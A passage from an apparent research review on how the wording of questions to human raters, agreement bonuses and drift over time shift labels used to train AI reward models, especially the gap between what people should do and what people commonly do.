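| Evidence about a community | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Information about the community, which the developer should keep |
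| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Votes for the losing side, if the majority decides |

Coyne recommends keeping the percentage of raters who give each answer, because the aim is to measure how opinion is divided. This works if a representative group of raters say what they themselves find offensive. With the wording suggested in the row on communities, raters instead report the majority's view, so if they all know that 60% of people object, they will all give the same answer and the percentages won't show the division.

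Coyne classifies InstructGPT as using raters to extend the designers' judgment, and Anthropic's and DeepMind's 2022 projects as using them to gather evidence. The classification of DeepMind's Sparrow is debatable, because Coyne treats testing raters against the designers' own answers as a clear sign that the raters are extending the designers' judgment. DeepMind tested its raters this way and kept data only from those who passed at least 75% of its comprehension checks.

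A pipeline can also combine roles that conflict. Coyne calls this self-defeat and gives the example of a developer who wants to learn a community's standards but dismisses raters for disagreeing with the designers. Coyne sees a minor case in Anthropic's project, arguing that the company diluted its workers' independent judgment by discussing hard cases with them on Slack. Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems, but they also used it to send some workers detailed instructions, so the criticism has some basis.

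Coyne uses the term "misattribution" for cases where a company's public account of its raters does not match what it did. For example, a company might choose members of the public because they agree with its staff, then announce that representatives of the public decided what its chatbot may say. If the chatbot then caused harm, the public would seem partly responsible for decisions the company had really made.

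What Coyne calls fragmentation is the problem closest to the confusion between "ought" and "is". OpenAI told its raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, her own idea of harm or the community's standards, and might not even be able to express her uncertainty. The labels would then mix answers to different questions, which Coyne thinks may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

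OpenAI's instructions were more detailed than that phrase suggests. They defined each of the three words, gave examples and explained how to weigh one against another. In an anonymous survey, all 19 contractors who replied agreed that the instructions made clear what to do. But they could still have understood the task differently. One rater may think "harmless" obviously means "acceptable to most users" while another thinks it obviously means "acceptable to me", and neither would have a reason to ask.

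Asking the same rater again would not reveal the difference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Agreement rates do not help much either, since raters can disagree because they understood the question differently or because they hold different opinions. To separate these explanations, researchers have to show similar groups of raters the same material and change only the question.

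## Experiments that change only the question

Four studies change the question raters answer, or the wording of what they rate, but none compares asking what people should do with asking what people do. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such comparison among people who label data for AI. Heinicke and colleagues asked how appropriate and how common the same choices were, but their participants were playing a money game and earned a prize for matching one another.

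In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) asked language models, rather than people, both questions about the same 697 scenarios. In each scenario, two candidates had identical qualifications and differed only in traits such as race. The model either predicted who was likely to be selected or decided who should be. Its score was how much more often it treated the candidates equally when asked who should be selected than when asked who was likely to be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 on average and GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, so changing the question had a large effect on one model and a small, opposite effect on the other. Even here, the question was not the only difference, because the "should" version also told the model to select one candidate or to decide each candidate's outcome. Without the instruction to select one, GPT-5.5 scored 0.02.

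### Listing features or judging violations

Suppose a block of flats bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. Raters can list each dog's features and let a computer apply the rule (feature labels), or they can judge directly whether the dog breaks the rule (violation labels). Balagopalan and colleagues found that the two methods give different results, although logically they should give the same ones.

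They wrote four codes, each with three features, and collected 2,000 items for each code.

| Setting | Items | An item breaks the code if it has any of these features |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Photographs of outfits | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meal | Photographs of food | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
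| Pet | Photographs of dogs | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Comment | Comments from online forums | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

For each item, 20 people on Mechanical Turk gave feature labels without seeing the code. Another 20 read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Nobody did both tasks in the same setting.

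In an invented example, eight of the 20 feature raters, who haven't seen the code, call a dog large. Five call it badly groomed, including two who also call it large. One of those who call it large also thinks it looks aggressive. The computer counts a violation for every rater who named at least one feature, which makes 8 + 3 = 11 raters, or 55%, even though no single feature convinced a majority. Of the 20 people who read the code, seven, or 35%, think the dog breaks it. A landlord who follows the majority would therefore turn the dog away based on the feature labels but accept it based on the violation labels.

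The average gap was about 20 percentage points in the Meal and Pet settings and about 10 points in the other two. These averages ignore direction. If feature labels gave 10 points more violations for one dog and 10 points fewer for another, the average gap would be 10 points even though neither kind of label was stricter overall. Feature labels were stricter overall in all four settings, by 15 to 20 points for meals and pets and by less than 8 points for clothing and comments.

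People who read the code were applying the same three-part test as the computer, so the fact that the computer's rule gives each dog three chances to fail does not explain the difference. For 11 of the 12 features, a smaller share of raters also found the feature present when they were judging a violation.

Close calls produced the largest differences. Balagopalan and colleagues tested each item separately and found a significant difference for 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals. Among meals whose feature labels already showed substantial disagreement, the figure was 63.3%. With only 20 raters on each side, this test detects only large gaps, and the gap in the dog example, 11 votes to seven, would not be significant. But the researchers had chosen items in which at least one feature could arguably be present, so ordinary photographs of dogs would probably include fewer close calls and show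 a smaller average gap.

People who read the code also know why they are looking at the dog, and a dog that seems average in a park may seem large in a flat. To test whether this knowledge explained the gap, the researchers recruited a third group to give feature labels with added context. In the Pet setting, for example, they told these raters that the aim was to find dogs that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". The feature labels still differed significantly from the violation labels in all four settings. For meals and pets, the context did not significantly change the feature labels. For comments, it raised the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%.

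Two further checks used smaller samples of the items. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference. It also didn't matter whether people judged the violation before or after looking for the features. A difference in pay remained, because violation labels took longer to give and the researchers paid slightly more for them.

### What the wrong labels cost, and why they differ

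Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on new items, using violation labels as the correct answers. Classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people had seen none. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20 to 40% noise to the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching to violation labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model, although results in that setting varied a lot.

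Which classifier makes more mistakes depends on which labels count as correct. The researchers argue that a system meant to automate people's judgments should reproduce the verdicts people would give, but they leave open whether people judge better when they settle the facts first. A landlord who wants to exclude every dog that most people would call large might prefer the feature labels. By that standard, the classifier trained on violation labels would make more mistakes.

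As for why people are more lenient when they judge violations, the researchers suggest that wrongly accusing someone seems worse than wrongly describing a photograph. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let *p* be how sure a rater is that the dog is large. If she wants to keep the expected harm from mistakes as low as possible, she should answer yes when:

p > cost of a wrong yes / (cost of a wrong yes + cost of a wrong no)

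If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, and a rater who is 60% sure answers that the dog is large. If a wrong accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 2/3, and the same rater, still 60% sure, answers that the dog does not break the code.

The experiment did not measure how bad raters thought each mistake was, and the results do not fit this explanation very well. The gaps were smallest for outfits and comments, where a rater could wrong the wearer or writer, and larger for meals, where no one in the photograph is being accused. This is not decisive, because the settings also differ in how vague their features are. Alternatively, some raters may have found the code too strict and seen no point in excluding a dog that was only slightly too big. Their violation labels would then partly reflect their own views of what should be allowed. Researchers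 could test the first explanation by telling some raters that a violation leads to a friendly reminder and others that it leads to eviction.

### Own opinion, written rules or a short definition

Raters who judge violations need to know the rule, and a second experiment varied how much of the rule they received. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20, and every rater labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. One group received own-view instructions, and another received guideline instructions with detailed written rules. The control group answered the same question as the guideline group but had only a short definition of hate speech.

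| Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

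κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance would produce most of the 73.9% agreement, because one label is much more common than the other. If two raters each give the common label to 80% of posts at random, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. The published figures for the own-view group imply chance agreement of about 67.4%, which gives κ = (0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674) = 0.20.

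Almost all the improvement came from the detailed guidelines. Although the own-view and control groups answered differently worded questions, raters within each group agreed with one another about equally often, and there was no systematic difference in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people given little guidance tend to apply their own views, even when the question mentions "criteria". A developer who changes the question from "Do you feel" to "Does this meet the criteria" may therefore get much the same labels. The evidence for this is limited to agreement within small groups, and two groups can be equally divided while one calls more posts hateful.

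The kappa of 0.78 shows that the guideline group was applying a shared rule, but not that the rule was good. Suppose the guidelines count a post as hateful only if it attacks a religion. Twenty careful raters would all accept a vicious post about disabled people, and their kappa could be 1. If the developer then added disability to the guidelines, the same raters would all reject the post, and their kappa could again be 1. Coyne makes a similar point, that agreement suggests raters have converged on some standard, which may have come from the facts or from the designers. When raters are supposed to represent the range of opinion in a population, we have no reason to expect them to agree much.

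Written guidelines have the advantage that outsiders can read the rule and object to it. In the own-view group, nobody can tell from a low kappa whether raters held different opinions or made mistakes. But neither instruction has raters estimate how many people find a post hateful or how often people write such posts, so even high agreement under guidelines doesn't measure either one.

### Better decisions or better outcomes

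The experiment closest to feedback training asked people to choose between two paths in a simple driving game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) wanted raters' choices to match the assumptions built into the algorithm that would learn from those choices.

In the game, a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Moves cost a point or more, and a coin is worth one point. Participants learned these rules and then saw pairs of short paths, usually three moves long, which began in the same place. The researchers changed only the question:

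- "Which path do you prefer?" (control group)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The last two questions can have different answers. Suppose the destination is six moves away. Path A collects a coin but takes the van three moves further from the destination, and path B takes it three moves closer. Path A has the better immediate outcome, because it loses 3 points and gains 1, whereas path B loses 3 and gains nothing. But after path A, the van has nine moves to go, so the whole trip takes 12 moves instead of six. The six extra moves lose 6 points and the coin gains only 1, so path A reflects worse decision-making by 5 points.

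The researchers knew the score for every move, so they could count how often people chose the path that each of these standards favours.

| Standard | Choices that matched it in the control group | Choices that matched it when the question named it |
|---|---|---|
| Better immediate outcomes | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Better decision-making | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Asking about immediate outcomes significantly raised the match, by 10.4 percentage points, while asking about decision-making made no significant difference. People in the control group were already choosing mostly by the quality of the decisions, so that question had less room to change anything. "Which path do you prefer?" was meant to be neutral, but participants had a usual way of answering it, which the researchers discovered only by comparing it with more specific questions.

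The 10-point shift comes from groups of only nine participants, who each made up to 50 usable choices. Ten points correspond to about 45 choices, so three people who changed 15 answers each could have produced the whole effect. One of the significance tests also treated choices by the same person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited, mainly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, so the results may not apply to less careful raters. Because these exclusions came after participants had been assigned to groups, the groups may also no longer have been comparable.

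Training had a larger effect than wording alone. In a separate experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to compare paths by their score so far, gave them practice with feedback, and then asked which path had the highest score so far. Agreement with that standard rose from 53.7% to 75.5%. Similar training in judging the quality of decisions raised agreement with that standard from 68.8% to 75.4%. Like the detailed hate-speech guidelines, the training showed people how to arrive at an answer.

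A follow-up experiment shows that a new wording can have unintended effects. The researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make them weigh both the points earned and where the van ended up. The question did not bring choices significantly closer to this intended standard, but by one measure it brought them significantly closer to the standard of good decision-making. Asking directly about better decision-making had no significant effect.

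When the researchers trained reward functions on choices from the original game, those collected with the two specific questions led to near-perfect driving more often than the control group's did. This happened even with the question about decision-making, which had hardly changed people's choices, so this result is weaker evidence than the shift in choices. The researchers could check the answers because the game has a known scoring system, but no such system exists for deciding which of two chatbot replies about abortion is better.

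### The same request in different words

If labels change when the wording changes, that does not show that raters noticed a difference in meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect of changing the wording while keeping the meaning the same. They mostly compared differently worded items and kept the rater's question constant, so their study tests how stable ratings are in general.

They searched PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, for similar requests that the same people had rated. Three pairs seemed equivalent to them. In one pair, both requests asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, but in different technical terms. Across the three pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0.

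| Pair of requests | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points | Average rating of each version |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |

The averages matter because developers usually combine ratings from several people. For the app, more than a fifth of raters changed their answer substantially, but the changes cancelled out in the average. For the reactor, the average moved by 15 points, so even a developer with many raters would have got a different result. Some of these differences may be reasonable, because a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. The Goldman Sachs pair, for example, asks about senior executives' degrees in one version and the chief executive's college in the other. That pair was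 still the most consistent of the three, probably because both requests are obviously harmless.

A rater's answers can change even when the question stays the same. In PRISM, one participant saw the greeting "Hello" and the same friendly reply three times, and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey on rewording, with only 15 participants and two pairs of requests. The average ratings of the two versions differed by 17.7 points, but the difference was significant for only one pair. Only two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a 17.7-point shift in the average would normally require more people to change their ratings that much. The survey materials also reword the rater's question, from "How much do you like this answer?" to "How much do you prefer this response?", but the published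 results cover only the pairs of requests.

The paper's best-known figure comes from removing inconsistent raters, not from rewording the question. Removing them changes the majority's harm label for 18.6% of requests. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped requests into themes, such as privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect from grouping the same person's ratings at random. People with high ratios counted as inconsistent.

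A high ratio can also be a sign of careful judgment. Suppose one privacy request is for help choosing a strong password and another is for help finding a stranger's home address. Someone who rates them 5 and 95 has distinguished between them sensibly, but her ratings vary more within the theme than those of someone who gives both 80. The raters classed as more consistent also rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing the others therefore made the labels stricter, but there is no independent evidence that it made them more accurate. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

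In the appendix's simulations, the researchers drew five raters at random for each request. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 majority labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Some labels would change if a developer drew another five people from the full group, so not every change is due to inconsistency.

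### What this means for "should" and "do"

Raters in these studies answered no questions about what people commonly do. The table compares the questions they answered with the four cells of the grid in the first section.

| Question | Closest cell |
|---|---|
| Is this dog large? | None (a fact about the dog) |
| Does this dog break the pet code? | None (someone else's rule) |
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | What should one do? (the rater's own evaluation, though of a post and not of an action) |
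| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | None (someone else's definition) |
| Which path has better immediate outcomes? | None (a comparison of results) |
| Which path reflects better decision-making? | What should one do? |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered one question close to "What do others do?", which was "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?", but rejected it in a vote among themselves. It would still have been an imperfect test, because experts in the game usually do what one should do.

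Still, the studies make it likely that replacing "should" with "do" would change many labels. Feature labels and violation labels differed by 10 to 20 points even though the same rule connected them, whereas the correct answers to "should" and "do" questions can themselves differ. In the littered garage, raters could correctly answer that people should take handbills home and that most people drop them, so the gap could be far larger than 20 points. For brushing one's teeth, it might be close to zero. An experiment that used mostly examples like tooth-brushing would find little difference on average and could miss a large difference in cases where approval and practice conflict.

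The leniency that Balagopalan and colleagues found does not predict which way the labels would move. People in their study may have been lenient because they were reluctant to accuse someone. A rater who says that most drivers litter accuses nobody in particular, and her answer depends on what she believes about drivers.

Changing one word might also have little effect because raters do not act on it. In the hate-speech experiment, the word "criteria" had little visible effect without detailed guidelines. If raters gave the same labels for "should" and "do", a researcher would not know whether approval and practice matched or whether everyone had answered the same question. It would help to explain each question with an example in which the two answers differ, and to ask raters afterwards which question they had answered, as König-Kersting did with the coordination game.

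A fair test would also need a group that sees the "should" question reworded with the same meaning. Suppose 70% of raters say that people "should" do something, 65% say that people "ought to", and 45% say that people "do". The 25-point gap between "should" and "do" is then much larger than the five-point gap from rewording alone. Without the "ought to" group, a sceptic could attribute the whole 25-point gap to the kind of instability that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

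To get a result for each item, a researcher would need larger groups than most of these studies used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 35% on a single yes-or-no item, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 95 raters for each question. Balagopalan and colleagues needed only 20 because they averaged over 2,000 items. Averaging would also work for "should" and "do", provided the researcher chose items on which the two answers were likely to differ in the same direction.

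## How labels drift between what is approved and what is common

A developer asks raters the same question all year: "Is this reply acceptable?" One reply tells a driver to drop an unwanted flier on the garage floor. In January the raters reject it because they think people should not litter. By June some raters accept it because everyone in that garage drops fliers, so they are now judging the reply by what people do instead of what people should do. Others still disapprove but accept it because they expect their colleagues to, so they are now predicting other people's views instead of giving their own.

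Both movements are label drift, in which raters come to answer a different question while the wording on the screen stays the same. Machine-learning researchers usually use the term differently. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) uses it for a change in how often each label occurs. That can happen without anyone reading the question differently, for example because the chatbot has started to write worse replies.

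### Common behaviour as evidence of approval

Eriksson and Strimling (2015) extend Cialdini's point that common behaviour shows what is sensible. They argue that because it is usually sensible to avoid disapproval, common behaviour is also evidence of what others approve of. A visitor who notices that nobody talks in a library can reasonably conclude that people there disapprove of talking.

People may link what is common with what is approved without deliberate reasoning. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) used the implicit association test, which uses people's sorting speed to measure how closely they connect two concepts, and found a strong association between "common" and "moral". In further experiments, participants inferred approval from frequency and frequency from approval. They also tended to confuse the two kinds of norm in memory tasks, so a rater whose guidelines asked what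 people should do might later remember being asked what people usually do.

A rater who thinks "most people do it, so most people must approve" is still trying to answer the "should" question. Her reasoning gives the right answer in the library, where people do what others approve of, but in the littered garage it leads her to answer the "do" question instead.

Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, measured how much people change their ratings of a behaviour when they learn how common it is. They ran six studies with 2,671 people. In five of the studies, participants read short scenes, such as someone cheating on a test or stealing a coworker's lunch, and rated the behaviour on scales from 0 to 100. They then answered ten trivia questions, which helped to disguise the study's purpose, and read and rated the scenes again. This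 time, the scenes told some participants that 20% of people were doing it and others that 80% were. The table gives the average change in ratings, in standard deviations.

| Question | After reading that 80% do it | After reading that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| Would most people approve of it? | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral do other people think it is? | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral do you personally think it is? | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.08 |
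| How likely would you be to do it? | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Learning that a behaviour was common made participants think others approved of it much more, but it hardly changed their own moral view. On the 100-point scale, changes in perceived approval differed by 24 to 30 points between people who read "80%" and people who read "20%", while changes in their own moral views differed by 1 to 6 points. The results were similar when the researchers asked what other people think one "should" do instead of what other people approve of.

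The effect on perceived approval was about 6 points larger for conventions, such as keeping quiet in a library, than for harmful acts, such as stealing. Labels about etiquette may therefore drift more easily than labels about serious harm.

Participants rated the same scenes before and after learning one new fact, so some may have guessed that the researchers wanted their answers to change. But if they had only been trying to please the researchers, their own moral ratings should have risen too. The figures in the table cover only bad or mildly disapproved behaviour, because participants' first ratings of the good behaviour were so high that they had little room to rise.

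Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas, however, report that frequency does affect people's own judgments. Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, found the same effect in nine experiments that varied how common selfish and altruistic behaviour was. Participants judged both kinds of behaviour as more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when it was common. The results may differ because Deutchman and colleagues used familiar acts, about which most adults already have an opinion, while Lindström and colleagues had participants judge behaviour that they met in an experimental game. If so, frequency is more likely to influence a rater's own view when a request is new to her than when she has thought about the question before.

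Surveys suggest that people in many countries associate what is common with what is moral. In *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people*, Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries about eight questionable behaviours, including cheating on taxes. People who thought a behaviour was more common tended to find it more justified. This does not show that believing a behaviour is common makes people approve of it, because someone who cheats on their taxes has a motive to say both that cheating is common and that it is justified.

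What seems common also depends on whom a rater observes. In Goldring and Heiphetz's *Sensitivity to Ingroup and Outgroup Norms*, participants expected a person to draw moral conclusions from what was common in that person's own group, but not from what was common in another group. *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* found that participants rated behaviour as more acceptable for the inhabitants of an imaginary city when a larger number of different people did it. Raters on a long project may read requests for the same thing from hundreds of users, which could make the request seem more acceptable to them, although neither study tested raters.

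### What people mean by "normal"

Some words invite both readings from the start. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 subjects, such as how much television a person watches in a day. About a third of the participants estimated the average amount, another third gave the ideal amount, and the rest said what a "normal" amount would be. These are four of the results:

| | Average | Ideal | "Normal" |
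|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television in a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Lies told in a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Students who cheat on an exam | 35% | 4% | 16% |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.8 | 4.0 | 18.5 |

The "normal" amount lay between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 subjects, about twice as many as expected by chance. One exception was lateness among doctors, where people apparently considered the usual amount normal.

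A mean between the average and the ideal could arise because each person blends the two, or because some people take "normal" to mean "average" while others take it to mean "as it should be". If 42% of participants had answered 4.0 hours of television and 58% had answered 2.3, the mean would also have been about 3.0. A later experiment suggests that at least some individuals blend the two. Participants saw 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool, each with a grade for how well it worked, and then adjusted a picture to a "normal" length. The researchers had varied both the average length and the best length. Of the individual answers, 47% fell between these two lengths, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When other participants set an "average" length instead, their answers did not shift towards the best length.

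A developer who wants to know what people do should ask about the "average" or "most people", and avoid "normal". Even the use of words that seem purely factual can depend slightly on what people approve of. Bear and Knobe calculated that people begin to call an amount of television "large" at 3.83 hours a day, slightly below what they consider average. The effect was small, but it suggests that a label such as "this dog is large" may depend partly on how large the rater thinks a dog should be.

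If the wording is ambiguous, the labels can mix judgments of what is approved with judgments of what is common from the first day of a project. A rater could also switch between the two meanings of a label such as "Expected / OK" in Social Chemistry 101 without noticing.

### A bonus for agreeing

Raters may also have a financial reason to stop giving their own view. Coyne describes two main ways for developers to check labels. They can compare a rater's answers with those of other raters or with answers the designers wrote. Either check can reward a rater for predicting somebody else's answer.

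Suppose a rater finds a chatbot's joke about religion unacceptable but expects 70% of the other raters to accept it. She earns a 10-cent bonus if her label matches that of another rater drawn at random. She can expect to earn it 70% of the time if she calls the joke acceptable but only 30% of the time if she answers honestly, so honesty costs her an average of 4 cents per label.

If a rater expects a share *q* of the others to disagree with her and the agreement bonus is *B*, honesty costs her (2*q* − 1) × *B* on average. With a 10-cent bonus, she loses less than half a cent when she expects an almost even split (*q* = 0.52), so she has little reason to be dishonest. She loses 8 cents when she expects 90% to disagree with her. Agreement bonuses therefore put the most pressure on people who know they are in a small minority, whose views a developer is least likely to hear about any other way.

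The type of check changes her chances considerably. The last row of this table applies if she thinks there is a 90% chance that the designers also find the joke unacceptable.

| Her label has to match | Chance of the bonus if she says "unacceptable" | Chance if she says "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| One other rater, drawn at random | 30% | 70% |
| The majority of five other raters | 16% | 84% |
| The designers' answer | 90% | 10% |

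The first two checks turn her job into the coordination game, which is useful to an economist who wants to know what people expect others to answer, but not to a developer who wants each rater's own view.

Checking labels against the majority can also reinforce raters' mistaken beliefs about each other. Suppose 60 of 100 raters find the joke unacceptable, but all 100 expect most of the others to accept it. If everyone gives the label they expect from the majority, all 100 will label the joke "acceptable" and earn the bonus. Raters who see the results will be more confident that their colleagues have no objection, and the developer may take the perfect agreement as a sign of careful work.

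Checking raters against the designers' answers cannot set off this spiral, because those answers do not change when raters conform. But it gives a rater an incentive to predict the designers' answers instead of her colleagues'. That is appropriate if her job is to apply company policy, but it would distort a survey of public opinion. An entrance test like OpenAI's gives applicants the same incentive, though only until they pass. Questions with a factual answer, such as whether a photograph shows a cat, can catch inattentive raters without favouring any moral view.

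This argument concerns what raters have a reason to do, and there is little evidence about how many do it. In dictator game experiments, paying for matches changed the ratings very little, but most participants' own views in that game already agree with the majority's. Raters who care about honesty, or who never work out how the bonus is calculated, may ignore it.

If raters do start predicting one another, their labels could then shift a second time, toward what people commonly do. In the studies by Deutchman and colleagues, information about common behaviour mainly changed what people thought others approved of. Litter on the floor is therefore useful evidence for a rater who has to guess what other raters will say about littering, though she could ignore it when giving her own view. Each step has some experimental support, but no experiment described here tested them together.

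### Raters who change over time

Raters can change how they label over a long project, and researchers have followed several groups of raters over time. None of the researchers asked about social norms, but their studies show how much labels can change while the instructions stay the same.

When a question has a correct answer, few raters seem to get much worse within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined 2,571 online workers who each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session for only 18 of them (0.7%). Some of those 18 also failed attention checks, so they had probably stopped trying. A question about what people should do has no answer key, so a developer could not as easily tell carelessness from a new reading of the question.

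Raters who judge tone or feeling over weeks can come to agree less with one another. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three native speakers of Setswana labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, neutral or negative. Their agreement fell by more than 32 points on the kappa scale over eight batches. It was almost perfect (0.98) for tweets they labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Two of the three also produced long runs of the same label, possibly without paying much attention. The time gap may not have caused the disagreement, because raters working at the same time could have been discussing the tweets, which would also raise their agreement.

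Having annotators unknowingly label the same items twice shows whether their individual labelling has changed. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, two annotators each repeated 80 items this way. One gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. In one group of papers, the second annotator called 5.6% of items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the next, though the rate was steady within each batch. The second batch was labelled on a different day, after the researchers had analysed the first. The increase could reflect a different mood, a new standard or something learned from the analysis. Among this annotator's repeats, only two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, too few to rule out chance.

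Labels can also change a great deal while their totals stay almost the same, so a developer who monitors only the totals would miss the change. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked 25 people to find 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 174 more over two weeks, and finally the original 30 again from scratch. The total number of technique labels went from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average people kept only about 65% of their labels for a given technique, and 41% for one called "Liking".

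Markiewicz and colleagues think that the annotators had become more skilled. They taught a language model with examples from the first round, and again with examples from the last, and compared its answers with labels from the middle of the project. With 30 examples, the overlap was 0.521 using early labels and 0.536 using late ones. This is weak evidence of greater skill, because the same annotators had produced the labels used as the correct answers. The late labels may have matched better because the annotators had settled into shared habits, perhaps helped by a group session after the first round. The study also had no group that relabelled the texts without doing the work in between, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

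Feedback can more directly change what raters report. In the driving game from the previous section, practice with feedback brought people's choices closer to the standard the researchers wanted. A supervisor who regularly corrects labels could unintentionally shift raters' labels in the same way, if the corrections favour replies that sound realistic over replies that give the right advice.

Sometimes labels change because the norm itself has changed. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, compared ratings of 12 behaviours in 22 societies with ratings collected 20 years earlier. On a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate), the average rating rose by 0.56 for crying and by 0.48 for listening to music on headphones, and fell by 0.34 for flirting. Moral norms change too.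 Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, estimated the direction and speed of change for 33 issues. Raters would therefore give different labels in different years even if they answered the "should" question faithfully both times. But a rise of 0.48 in 20 years is only about 0.02 a year, so changes like these matter more to a developer reusing an old dataset than to one explaining a shift in labels between January and June.

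### What a reward model learns from a mixture

Suppose raters compare two replies to the driver with the flier. Reply A says to take it home, and reply B says to drop it. A share *s* of the raters choose the reply that fits what people should do, and the rest choose the one that fits what people do. If p<sub>should</sub> and p<sub>do</sub> are the probabilities that a rater in each group chooses A, the overall probability is:

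P(A) = s × p<sub>should</sub> + (1 − s) × p<sub>do</sub>

To illustrate with invented numbers, let p<sub>should</sub> be 0.8 and p<sub>do</sub> be 0.3. Then P(A) = 0.3 + 0.5s. Under the reward model formula from the first section, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of P(A) / (1 − P(A)).

| Share answering "should" (*s*) | Probability of choosing A | A's lead in reward score |
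|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| 0.0 | 0.30 | −0.85 |

At *s* = 0.4 the two replies tie. Below that, the reward model ranks the advice to litter above the advice to take the flier home, although 80% of the people who consider what is right prefer the latter. The tipping point is where P(A) equals one half:

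s = (0.5 − p<sub>do</sub>) / (p<sub>should</sub> − p<sub>do</sub>)

If littering were more common and p<sub>do</sub> were only 0.1, the ranking would flip at about *s* = 0.57, when only about 43% of raters were answering the "do" question. If both probabilities are above one half, mixing the two questions can shrink A's lead but can't reverse the ranking.

Many developers would not see the lead shrink. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, developers currently train reward models to predict the majority label. With enough raters for each pair of replies, the majority would choose A whenever *s* is above 0.4 and B whenever it is below. The training data would look the same as *s* fell from 1 to 0.41, and then the label would reverse after a small further fall. A developer who keeps the percentages would see A's share decline steadily from 80% to 50% and have time to investigate.

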